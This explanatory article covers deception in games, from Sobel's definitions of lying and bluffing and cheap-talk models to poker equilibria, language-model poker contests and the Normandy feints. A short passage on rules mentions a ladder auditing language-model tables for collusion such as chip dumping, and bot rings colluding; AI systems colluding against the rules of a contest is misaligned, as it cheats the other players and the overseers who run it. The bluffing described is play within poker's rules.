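# Deception and Counter-Deception in Games and Rule-Governed Contests

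## What counts as deception in a game

Deception is common in many games and rule-governed contests, including poker, war, elite sport and financial trading. One side knows something the other would like to know, such as the cards in a hand or the beach where an army will land, and acts to leave the other side mistaken or unsure about it. The other side knows this may be happening, so it checks and discounts what it hears, punishes the deception it catches, and sometimes plants a falsehood of its own. The main tools for analysing these contests come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide.

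People use "lying", "misleading" and "bluffing" almost interchangeably, but the rules of a contest often allow one and punish another, and a player can lie without misleading anyone, or mislead without lying. The economist Joel Sobel has proposed definitions that distinguish the three.

### A coin, a message and a guess

A fair coin lies under a cup. One player, the sender, looks at it and announces "heads" or "tails". The other, the receiver, hears the announcement and guesses which side is up. The side facing up is the state of the world, which is the sender's private information because only she has seen it. Each player has a payoff for each outcome, a number that represents how much they value it. In the table, the sender's payoff comes first.

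| | He guesses tails | He guesses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows tails (state 0) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Coin shows heads (state 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The receiver wants to guess correctly how the coin landed. The sender wants him to guess correctly when it is heads, but does not care what he guesses when it is tails.

Let the message "tails" be A and the message "heads" be B. A sender might always say B when the coin shows heads, but choose between A and B with equal probability when it shows tails. This is a mixed strategy, which means she chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A player who chooses well mixes only between actions that give her the same expected payoff, and these payoffs make A and B equally good for a sender who sees tails.

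In 400 rounds, the coin shows heads about 200 times, and the sender sends B every time. In the other 200 it shows tails, and the sender sends B in about 100 of them. The receiver therefore hears B about 300 times, and the coin shows heads in about 200 of those rounds, so after B he should put probability 2/3 on heads. After A he can be certain of tails. These probabilities follow from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a state (here 1/2) by the chance of the message in that state, then divides by the total chance of the message.

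P(heads | B) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

He therefore guesses heads after B and tails after A. Neither he nor the sender can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a set of strategies with this property is called an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, he guesses right three times in four.

### Lies, deception, damage and bluffs

The sender's strategy comes from an example in Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), which leaves the payoffs and probabilities open. Sobel's definition of a lie requires only a shared language that gives each message an accepted meaning. A message is a lie if the sender believes that meaning is false, so saying B when the coin lands tails is a lie. It would still be a lie if the receiver couldn't hear it or if both players were joking, and ironic statements are usually lies under this definition. Some philosophers also require an intention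 to deceive. Sobel does not, and cites in support a study by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who asked people to judge eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

A message is deceptive in a given state if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Sobel defines "closer" to mean that the belief after the deceptive message is a blend of the belief the other message would have produced and a belief that rules out the true state. In the coin game, suppose the coin shows tails (state 0). The receiver would have put probability 1 on tails after message A, but he puts only 1/3 on it after B. His belief after B is one part the belief A would have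 produced and two parts a belief that rules out tails, so B is deceptive in state 0.

The receiver knows the sender's strategy and has correctly calculated that a third of her B messages come from tails. Hearing B still leaves him further from the truth than hearing A would have.

A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision in that state. Sending B when the coin shows tails makes him guess wrong, so it is damaging as well as deceptive. A message can also be deceptive without being damaging. If the coin shows heads only one time in five and the sender keeps the same habits, Bayes's rule gives a 1/3 probability of heads after B, so the receiver guesses tails whatever she says. Sending B when the coin shows tails still moves his belief away from the truth, but he guesses correctly anyway.

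A *bluff* is a deceptive action that the sender would not choose if the receiver knew the truth. A large bet on a poor poker hand is the standard example, since opponents who could see the cards would call it and win. Saying "B" when the coin lands tails is not a bluff, because if the receiver could see the coin, the sender's words would make no difference and she would have no reason to prefer other words. People can also distort their behaviour because of private information without deceiving anyone. In the classic model of education as a signal of ability, able workers do extra study purely to prove their ability, and employers correctly infer that they are able.

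Under these definitions, a lie can fail to deceive. Suppose every referee adds ten points to a candidate's true score, and every employer knows it. If a candidate worth 70 gets a letter that says 80, the employer subtracts ten and reaches the correct belief despite the lie. Sobel notes that people sometimes call this puffery. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) showed that such exaggeration can be a stable equilibrium when the cost of lying rises with the size of the lie. Each sender exaggerates until the cost of going slightly further would equal the gain, and the receiver infers the truth.

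If one scrupulous referee writes "70" about a candidate worth 70, the employer still subtracts the usual ten and believes 60. The statement is true but deceptive, because "80" would have produced an accurate belief. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) likewise argues that a literally true company report can mislead a reader who has learned to expect bias.

A player can also deceive by telling the truth to build trust. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which some senders had interests opposed to the receiver's and one period mattered much more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, these senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic earned more on average than the other strategies observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie did not become cautious when the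 key period came.

Two of Sobel's results limit when deception can occur. First, a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores messages. His belief is the same after message A as after message B, so neither leaves him closer to the truth than the other, and she does not cause his errors, however large. She may still be lying. If she says "heads" every time and he has stopped listening, half her statements are lies, though none is deceptive. Second, a sender cannot deceive in a fully revealing equilibrium, where every state produces its own message. The receiver ends up certain of the true state, so no other message could have brought him closer to it. The inflated references are an example. Deception in equilibrium can therefore occur only when messages carry some, but not all, of the information about the state.

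### Whether deception can survive in equilibrium

Not everyone accepts that the rational receiver of B has been deceived. Kartik and colleagues define deception as inducing false beliefs by communication and exploiting them to one's own advantage, and they call such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". The receiver in an equilibrium knows the sender's strategy and corrects for it. After B he puts the probability of heads at 2/3, and this belief is not false, because over many such rounds the coin does show heads two times in three. On this view, bluffing in poker is not deception, because the bluffer exploits a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect. Deception then requires a victim who reasons imperfectly. In one version of Kartik and colleagues' model, inflated language deceives receivers who take every message literally, while sophisticated receivers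 decode it. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) likewise starts from players who have only a coarse idea of their opponents' strategies.

Sobel compares a message with the others the sender could have sent, which guarantees that the sender always has some way of not deceiving. Using the receiver's prior belief as the baseline would lose that guarantee, and it could count a sender as deceptive even when his words had no effect on the receiver. Sobel's comparison also keeps the definition from being too narrow or too broad. Hardly anything would qualify if the receiver had to rule out the truth entirely, since only a very naive receiver would do so. Counting any belief short of certainty in the truth would include far too much, even cases where no available message would have convinced the receiver. Sobel also sees no reason to require that the deceiver profit, or to confine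 deception to communication, since a troop movement can mislead as well as a sentence.

The two sides agree on every number in the coin game, and Sobel grants that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average". They disagree about whether to judge the sender's strategy across all rounds or her message in this one. For the study of contests, the single round seems the better unit. A player who folds the winning hand has lost the pot, even if his beliefs about such bets are right in the long run. It would also be odd to exclude bluffs and feints between competent opponents from the subject, as the rival definition would.

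Some readers will find Sobel's definition too broad. Under it, a seller who knows of two faults in a car and admits to only one has deceived the buyer, even though he is better informed than before, because she could have admitted to both. Recent technical work still often uses the word as Sobel does. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) models a defender who allocates resources among assets while an attacker tries to infer which asset matters. It reserves the term "purposeful deception" for belief manipulation that arises within an equilibrium because it improves the defender's results. It contrasts this with deception for its own sake, which a designer can produce by rewarding a program for misleading the attacker and which may make the defence worse.

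### Cheap talk

The coin game is an example of cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe in *Cheap Talk* as communication by costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages. Such messages can be worthless. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words have no connection with the state and the receiver sensibly ignores them. But the messages can also have large effects if people act on them, and whether people should do so depends on what the speaker wants.

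Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The firm wants to give her a demanding job if it is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, the firm can believe what she says about her ability. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability regardless, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

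*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a case between these, in which the two sides want similar but not identical things. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, the sender wants the action to be 1/20 higher, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they want. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would shade every one upward, so only vague reports can survive in equilibrium. The most informative equilibrium has three messages, meaning "below 2/15", "between 2/15 and 7/15" and "above 7/15", and the receiver answers each with the midpoint of its range (1/15, 3/10 or 11/15).

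Take a sender whose state is exactly 7/15. Her ideal action is 31/60. The middle message gets her 18/60 and the top one 44/60, each of them 13/60 away from what she wants, so she is indifferent. Anyone lower down finds that the only exaggeration on offer is too big to be worth it. As the two sides' preferences move closer together the equilibrium can support more and finer intervals, and as they move apart the intervals merge until only babbling remains. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one; the theorem itself stands.)

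Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, are at the far end. The coin game becomes zero-sum if the sender wins a point when the receiver guesses wrong and loses one when he guesses right, and the receiver's payoffs are the reverse. *When Less is More* (2025) studies a game of this form. If her messages helped him guess right 60 per cent of the time, she could do better by choosing them at random, which would push him back to 50. If they made him guess right less than half the time, he could do better by ignoring them, which would also bring him to 50. In equilibrium neither player can do better by changing strategy, so he must be right exactly half the time, just as if she had said nothing. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, calls this the grain of truth in the intuition that talk is cheap.

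The argument depends on messages having no direct effect on payoffs. A poker bet puts chips at risk, and soldiers sent to the wrong front are missing from the right one. An opponent cannot safely ignore actions like these, so they can carry information even between enemies. Sobel finds that when a privately informed player in a zero-sum game randomizes among her visible actions, the equilibrium typically involves deception.

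### What a rule can do about it

A rule can permit deception, forbid some forms of it, or forbid it altogether. Economists have models that roughly match these cases. In cheap-talk games, lying does not in itself lower the sender's payoff. In disclosure games, the sender may withhold information but cannot state a falsehood. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the range between these two, where lying is possible but lowers the sender's payoff.

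Where the rules permit deception, as in poker, the receiver's protection is his own scepticism.

A rule that forbids lies but allows silence can still lead sellers to reveal what they know. Sobel (2007) explains why in *Signaling Games*. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale of one to ten and can prove it. The seller with a ten will show it. Buyers then know that silence means nine or less, so the seller with a nine gains by showing hers, and so on down the scale, until buyers take silence to mean the lowest grade. This reasoning fails if buyers can't be sure that a seller knows her own grade, because a seller with a three can then stay silent and pass for one who doesn't know hers. Her silence is deceptive under Sobel's definition, even though it isn't a lie.

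A rule can cover cases like hers only if it is based on the effect on the audience. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a consumer acting reasonably about something material to that consumer, and omissions can count. Materiality is part of what Sobel calls damage, so even this broad prohibition does not cover harmless deception.

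Banning lies does not by itself make senders honest. Sobel discusses a game by the economist Kristóf Madarász in which the receiver can pay to check a claim. Suppose that, in a similar version of the coin game, a claim of "heads" earns the sender 1 whatever the receiver guesses, but she pays a fine of 2 if he checks and finds a tail. If he checks half of all such claims, lying about a tail earns her 1 minus an expected fine of 1, or zero, the same as admitting the tail. She is therefore willing to lie about half of all tails. If she does, a claim of "heads" is true with probability 2/3, as before. A receiver who does not check will be wrong one time in three, so checking is worth up to 1/3 to him. If the cost of checking varies evenly from 0 to 2/3 between receivers, exactly half of them will check, which is the rate that leaves her willing to keep lying about half of all tails despite the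 ban and the fine.

Rule-makers must also choose whether to penalise false statements or misleading ones. Perjury law can penalise a literal falsehood even if nobody believed it, while consumer law can penalise a true statement that misleads by selective emphasis. Bertomeu and Cheynel model both approaches with a sender who has to report in an imperfect language, as a job-seeker must describe her ability through grades and credentials that capture it only roughly. Heavier penalties for departing from the literal record reduce exaggeration, but they also lead her to pass on the record's errors, so the reader learns less. Heavier penalties for leaving the reader with a wrong belief lead her to correct those errors. She also exaggerates more, but the reader can predict the exaggeration and adjust for it. The most efficient way they find to convey nearly full information is to penalise deception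 heavily and tolerate some lying. This would be harder to enforce, because proving deception requires evidence of what the audience understood, while proving a statement false requires only comparing it with the facts.

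## Poker: how often to bluff

The rules of poker let a player bet as much on a worthless hand as on the best one. Her opponents protect themselves mainly by judging how often she bluffs, and in simple versions of the game they can calculate how often she should.

Poker players compete for a pot of chips. When a player bets, each opponent must match the bet (call) or give up the hand (fold). If they all fold, the bettor takes the pot without showing her cards. If someone calls, the best hand wins. In poker, a bluff in Sobel's sense is a bet on a hand that will lose if someone calls.

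### A single bet

Suppose the pot holds P chips and no more cards will be dealt. The bettor knows whether her hand wins or loses. The caller has a middling hand, which beats all her bluffs and loses to all her genuine bets. The bettor can either bet B chips or check (decline to bet). If she checks, they compare hands.

Calling gains him P + B if she is bluffing and costs him B if she isn't. If a fraction x of her bets are bluffs, a call is worth on average

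x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

Folding is worth zero, so if the expression is positive he should always call, and she should then stop bluffing. If it is negative he should always fold, and she should then bluff with every weak hand. Neither situation is stable, so in equilibrium the expression equals zero, which gives x = B/(P + 2B).

In equilibrium, the bettor's opponent calls just often enough that her bluffs break even on average. A bluff wins her the pot, P, when he folds and loses her the bet, B, when he calls. If he calls with probability c, a bluff is worth (1 − c)P − cB on average, which is zero when c = P/(P + B).

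For a bet the size of the pot (B = P), one third of her bets should be bluffs and he should call half the time. If she bets twice the pot, two fifths of her bets should be bluffs and he should call one third of the time. Her bluffing rate comes from his payoffs and his calling rate from hers, because each player's frequency has to leave the other with nothing to gain by changing.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, and a player who holds the winning hand half the time can bet 100. In 200 hands she bets her 100 winners and 50 of her losers, and gives up on the other 50. When she bets, her opponent should put probability 2/3 on her having the winning hand, as the receiver did in the coin game after hearing "heads". She averages 75 chips a hand this way. If she never bluffed, he would fold to every bet and she would average 50. The bluffs only break even, and the extra 25 chips come from her winning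 hands, because he now has to call half of those bets.

### Kuhn's three-card game

In that example only one player had a secret and only she could bet. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a game in which both players have secrets but which is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. If she bets, the second player calls or folds. If she checks, he can check or bet. If he checks, the higher card wins. If he bets, she calls or folds.

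Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack. The first player should check a queen, because if she bets, a jack will fold and a king will call. The harder choices are how often to bluff with a jack and how often to call with a queen.

The first bet goes into a pot of 2, so P = 2 and B = 1, and the formula gives 1/4 as the share of bets that are bluffs. A second player who holds the queen knows that the first player was equally likely to be dealt the jack or the king. For one bet in four to be a bluff, the first player must bet the king three times as often as the jack. If she bets the jack with probability α, she bets the king with probability 3α. Since 3α can't exceed 1, α can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

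She must also call with probability α + 1/3 when she checks a queen and he bets. The α is needed because betting some kings at once leaves fewer kings among the hands she checks, so she has to call more often with queens.

The second player has only one optimal strategy. He always bets or calls with the king, bluffs with the jack one time in three after a check, and calls with the queen one time in three. When the first player bluffs with a jack, the second player is equally likely to hold a king or a queen, so he calls 2/3 of the time overall, which equals P/(P + B).

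All the first player's optimal strategies have the same value, and α = 0 is the easiest to verify. With this strategy, she never opens with a bet, even with a king. Her jacks lose 1 chip on average, her queens lose 1/3 and her kings win 7/6, which comes to −1/18 of a chip per hand. So the first player doesn't need to bluff, as long as she also never opens with a bet when she has a king, but the second player does. The first player loses 1/18 because she has to act first, and players who alternate seats break even.

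### What safe play costs

A first player who uses one of these strategies loses no more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, even against an opponent who knows her full strategy but not her card. Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of this standard by its exploitability, which is zero at equilibrium. *BluffJAX* (2026), a software suite of hidden-information games, defines exploitability as the net gain of an optimal opponent.

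The table returns to the single bet of 100 chips into a pot of 100, and gives the bettor's average winnings per hand.

| | He calls 40% of bets | He calls 50% | He calls every bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bluffs with half her losing hands | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| She bluffs with all of them | 80 | 75 | 50 |
| She never bluffs | 70 | 75 | 100 |

The first row is the equilibrium strategy. It earns her an average of 75 whatever he does, so he can't reduce her winnings, but she also earns nothing extra if he folds too often or never folds. To take advantage of a player who folds too often, she has to bluff more, which raises her average to 80. If he notices and starts calling every bet, her average drops to 50.

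She is therefore risking 25 chips a hand to gain 5, based on an estimate of how often he calls. She would need to see him respond to about a hundred bets before she could distinguish a calling rate of 40 per cent from one of 50 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. He may also be folding on purpose in small pots so that she will bluff into him in a large one, much as some senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment told the truth until the period that mattered.

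Equilibrium play does profit from some errors. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expected-value mistakes, which are actions that lose money even against an equilibrium opponent, from frequency mistakes, which are reasonable actions taken too often or too rarely. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors makes only frequency mistakes. He breaks even against an opponent who randomises evenly, and loses every round to one who always plays paper. Real poker is so complicated that nearly everyone makes expected-value mistakes as well, so a program can win a great deal without adapting to its opponent.

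### Programs that learned to bluff

*Poker AI* (Pinheiro, 2026) traces the programs that did so. In 2015, Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In 2017, Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes. Their next program, Pluribus, did the same with six players in 2019.

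All three are based on versions of counterfactual regret minimisation. A program plays against a copy of itself and works out how much better each action it passed over would have done. This difference is called regret, and the program then chooses the actions with the most regret more often. Suppose that early on in Kuhn's game the copy folds every queen to a bet. Betting the jack then wins 1 chip from a queen and loses 2 to a king, an average loss of half a chip, while checking it loses a whole chip. The program therefore begins to bet its jacks. Once it does so often, the copy does better by calling with queens, which makes betting the jack less attractive. The strategies swing back and forth, but in a two-player zero-sum game their averages approach equilibrium.

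Such a program can work out when to bluff from the rules and payoffs alone, without a concept of lying. Its bluffs still count as bluffs under Sobel's definition, which does not require an intention to deceive. The difficulty is scale. The no-limit game has more than 10^164 possible positions, and *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the computing behind Libratus at over 15 million core-hours.

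Pluribus's success is harder to explain with the theory, because the equilibrium guarantee holds only for two players. In a three-player version of Kuhn's game with a fourth card, the second player can shift expected winnings from one opponent to the other without changing his own average or leaving equilibrium, so a player can lose money without making a mistake.

### Language models at the table

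Language models learn poker from text, including strategy books and forum discussions, and since 2025 they have played one another in several public contests. The early ones were small. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes a five-day event among nine models that lasted about 3,800 hands. OpenAI's o3 won, and most of the models struggled with bluffing. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) put 17 models at ten-seat tables for 20,000 hands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came third with a cautious style, so a model could place high without playing very aggressively. Luck was a serious problem, because one model's final chip count swung widely when the seating stayed the same but the shuffles differed.

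*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a poker contest in February 2026 on Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle that also hosts chess and the party game Werewolf. The contest dealt every hand twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives results for ten models over 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and had a winning record against all nine opponents. Next came o3 with 29.7 and xAI's Grok 4 with 27.1. A strong human professional wins around 5 against other people.

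The organisers told the models to play equilibrium poker by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent. They also showed both players' cards after every hand, which makes exploitation easier than in ordinary poker. Grok 4 seems to illustrate the trade-off in the table above. When an opponent opened with a raise, it raised again 57 per cent of the time, often with very poor cards, while no other model did so more than 36 per cent of the time. This won a lot of chips from weak players, but Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Aggression alone does not explain its profits, since GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98 per cent of its hands and lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands.

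The newest standings, in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), cover 28 models and almost three million hands, up to early October 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, although the margins of error overlap. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have no poker rating yet. Skill at other games seems to be a poor guide to skill at poker. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks tenth of 39 models across the suite of ten games but second from last at poker.

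A model can top such a table by beating weak opponents, so it is useful to also test models against a fixed, very strong opponent. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that plays close to equilibrium, and every model lost. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, more than the 65 it would have lost by folding every hand. Li and colleagues later measured a loss of about 13 for GPT-5.5.

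Provost and colleagues also found that GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening raise only with the very best starting hands and called with nearly everything else. Hardly any of those re-raises were bluffs, so an observant opponent could fold to them. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so the test did not penalise the models for being predictable, and an opponent that adapted would presumably have won more. The models' losses came from expected-value mistakes, some very basic. In about 2 per cent of hands, for example, GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards were of the same suit.

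The models can explain the theory of bluffing quite well but seem to have trouble applying it. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch between a model's reasoning and its play a "knowing-doing gap". When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 rules from expert players, selected by a program to fit each situation, its loss fell from about 13 big blinds per 100 hands to 6. Playing by the same rules without a language model resulted in a loss of 13.

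Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found a similar gap in three much smaller models, which played Kuhn poker and four other small games. They separately asked each model about the opponent's hidden cards or other hidden state, and its actions fitted its stated beliefs little better than chance. The equilibrium strategy varied with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of these the model always took the same action. This rigid play was partly due to a setting that always selects the model's most likely output. Adding a little randomness made it much less common, but the mismatch between actions and stated beliefs remained.

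Only one of these contests scored bluffing separately. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) rated seven models on whether their bets with weak hands were deliberate, plausible and successful, using another language model to judge intent. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.83 out of 1, and finished second in chips to Claude Opus 4.6. The results cover only 1,000 hands, so they are weak evidence about how much bluffing skill helps a player win.

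### Where the rules draw the line

Poker's rules allow a player to mislead with any legal bet, and to check a king hoping an opponent will bluff. They forbid marked cards, collusion between players and, in online play, software that helps a player decide.

The single-bet game shows why marked cards differ from bluffing. A cheat who can read the bettor's hand folds to all her winners and calls all her bluffs. If the bettor keeps to the equilibrium strategy, her average falls from 75 chips to 25, because that strategy protects her only against opponents who have to guess her hand.

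Collusion exploits the missing guarantee at larger tables. Partners can tell each other their cards, avoid betting against each other (soft play), or lose chips to each other on purpose (chip dumping). Any one of these hands may look like ordinary bad play, so a referee has to look for a pattern over many hands. Softmax runs a poker ladder for language models and audits its six-player tables for such patterns. The audit measures how much each player gives up to each other player compared with the rest of the field, and Softmax reports suspicious pairs without docking their scores.

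Software help does not reveal hidden cards, but it does calculations for one player that the others have to do in their heads. Online poker rooms look for such programs and ban the accounts that use them. In *AI Poker Bots*, Patrickson describes rings of bots that work together, which also breaks the rule against collusion.

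## The Normandy landings: deceiving an opponent who reasons imperfectly

Over thousands of hands, poker players can learn how often an opponent bluffs, but the Allied invasion of France in June 1944 happened only once. The Germans had to judge whether the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais, the coast nearest England, or further west in Normandy, and they judged wrongly.

### Operation Fortitude

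Calais was the natural place to land because the crossing from Dover kept supply lines short and there were plenty of roads on the other side. The Germans could see this too. The Allied planners chose Normandy and mounted Operation Fortitude, a kind of ruse that the law of war permits, to keep German forces at Calais.

In *Feints* (2006), the economists Hendricks and McAfee describe how the Allies invented a First US Army Group under General George Patton, with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. Operators sent large volumes of coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, real troops held manoeuvres nearby, and the Allies fed false information to enemy agents they had identified. They also dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, and kept bombing Calais after the landings had begun. Slides by Hendricks and McAfee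 also describe dummy paratroopers that gave off smoke and played recorded gunfire.

The German high command took the Normandy landings for a diversion. Nineteen divisions stayed at the Pas de Calais after D-Day to meet an invasion that never came, and the deception held for several critical days. Some of those divisions might have stayed anyway, since Calais was worth guarding even without a fake Allied army across the Channel.

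### Why the Germans should have ignored the fake army

Rubber boats cost very little compared with a real invasion force, and the Germans knew that the Allies wanted to mislead them. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) therefore treats the fake army as cheap talk with the plain meaning "we will attack Calais". Its model, published in 2003, starts from a zero-sum game. The table shows the Allies' gain, which is also the Germans' loss.

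| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The number a is greater than 1, because an undefended Calais was a better prize than an undefended Normandy.

In a zero-sum game the receiver ignores cheap talk, so in equilibrium the two sides play as if nobody had sent a message. If the Germans defend Normandy with probability q, attacking Calais is worth aq to the Allies and attacking Normandy is worth 1 − q. The Allies are therefore indifferent when q = 1/(1 + a), and the Germans are indifferent when the Allies attack Calais with the same probability.

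With a = 1.5, the Allies attack Normandy 60 per cent of the time and the Germans defend Calais 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The 1944 outcome, in which the Allies attacked Normandy while the Germans defended Calais, therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An unopposed landing at Calais has a probability of 0.16. In the remaining cases, the Germans defend the place the Allies attack.

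Events with a probability of 0.36 happen often, so the figure alone is weak evidence against the theory. The bigger problem is that the fake army has no effect on the probability, which would still be 0.36 if the Allies had left the dummy boats in a warehouse or moored them where they suggested a landing in Normandy. Crawford also asks why the Allies, if they expected a feint to work, did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the better prize.

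### Believers, inverters and sophisticated players

Crawford's solution is to let some players be boundedly rational, meaning that they reason less fully than an equilibrium assumes. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes him. A sender who thinks one step further lies, because he expects the receiver to believe him. A receiver who expects that lie does the opposite of what the message suggests. A sender who expects this reversal tells the truth again, and so on. However many steps they take, each boundedly rational sender is either a truth-teller or a liar, and each boundedly rational receiver is either a believer or an inverter.

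All the simple senders attack Calais. The liars announce Normandy and expect to draw the defence there. Apart from plain honesty, the truth-tellers' main reason for announcing Calais is that they expect the defender to disbelieve them and guard Normandy.

There are also sophisticated players, who cannot see which type they are facing but know how common each type is. They choose the best response to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players.

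In Crawford's worked example, a = 1.4, liars outnumber truth-tellers three to one, and believers outnumber inverters three to one. If c stands for that ratio of three, a sophisticated attacker feints at Calais and attacks Normandy in equilibrium when

believers < c/(ac + 1) = 0.58 of receivers

sophisticated senders < a/(1 + a + c) = 0.26 of senders

Suppose that out of 100 possible attackers, 20 are sophisticated, 20 are truth-tellers and 60 are liars. A sophisticated defender sees an army that seems to be heading for Calais. Only the 20 truth-tellers, who would attack Calais, and the 20 sophisticated attackers, who would attack Normandy, would create that appearance, so the two targets are equally likely. If he defends Normandy, he loses 1.4 when the attack comes at Calais, an average loss of 0.7. If he defends Calais, he loses 1 when the attack comes at Normandy, an average loss of 0.5.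 He therefore defends Calais, even though he knows the army he sees may be a decoy.

If the army had seemed to be heading for Normandy, only the liars could have created that impression, and they attack Calais. So the defender protects Calais whatever he sees.

Suppose that out of 100 possible defenders, 54 are believers, 18 are inverters and 28 are sophisticated. An attacker who feints at Calais and lands in Normandy beats the believers and the sophisticated defenders, and these 82 wins, worth 1 each, give an average gain of 0.82. If he feints at Normandy and lands at Calais, he beats only the believers, and 54 wins worth 1.4 each give an average of about 0.76. Landing in Normandy is better, even though Calais is the greater prize, because the sophisticated defenders always defend Calais. With more than 58 per cent believers, he should feint at Normandy and land at Calais instead, but Crawford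 thinks so many believers may be less realistic.

By Sobel's definition, the believers are deceived but the sophisticated defender is not. The fake army leaves him thinking that Normandy is as likely as Calais, while the opposite message would have left him certain of Calais, which is further from the truth. He loses the battle, but not because of the fake boats. If the German command reasoned like the sophisticated defender, Fortitude did not affect where it put its divisions. Its conviction after D-Day that the real invasion was still to come looks more like a believer's reasoning, although Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, admits that the history was "much more complex".

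The two conditions are also restrictive. With three believers to every inverter, believers stay below 58 per cent only if more than 23 per cent of defenders are sophisticated. Crawford is right that the model needs no unexplained difference in sophistication between the two sides, but if they are equally sophisticated, the sophisticated share of each must lie between 23 and 26 per cent. If a falls to 1.2, the range widens to 13 to 23 per cent. There is an upper limit because, when sophisticated attackers are too common, a defender who sees an army heading for Calais should suspect a feint and move to Normandy, so the attacker has to start randomising.

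If sophisticated players are common on both sides, they randomise in a way that cancels the gain from fooling simple players, and every type earns what it would without messages. Simple players are then at no disadvantage, which Crawford suggests could allow them to survive in the long run.

### Feints that use up real forces

Bombs dropped on Calais could not be used in Normandy, so part of Fortitude was not cheap talk. Hendricks and McAfee model feints of this kind, which divert real force. An attacker divides one unit of force between two sites. The defender receives an imperfect report of which site has the larger force, then divides one unit of his own between them. If only one site matters, the attacker's payoff is his force there minus the defender's.

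When reports are very unreliable, a small diversion is enough to leave the defender unsure which target is real. He splits his force evenly, while the attacker sends nearly all of his to the real target and has an advantage there of close to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

When reports are nearly perfect, a small feint does not fool the defender. A large feint also fails if the attacker always uses one, because the defender will go to the other site. The attacker therefore randomises between committing everything to the real target and sending just under half there and the rest to the decoy. The defender sends three quarters of his force to wherever the larger army appears to be. An all-out attack then gives the attacker an advantage of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and a feint gives him about 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

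Between these extremes, the attacker gains nothing when the report names each site as often as the share of his force there, so that a site with 70 per cent of his force is named 70 per cent of the time. Past that point, better reconnaissance helps the attacker, because he can plant a false report with a smaller feint. Before it, better reconnaissance hurts him, although Hendricks and McAfee prove this only for a risk-neutral defender.

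If the defender ignored the reports, the attacker would have no reason to waste troops on a feint, so the reports would become useful to the defender.

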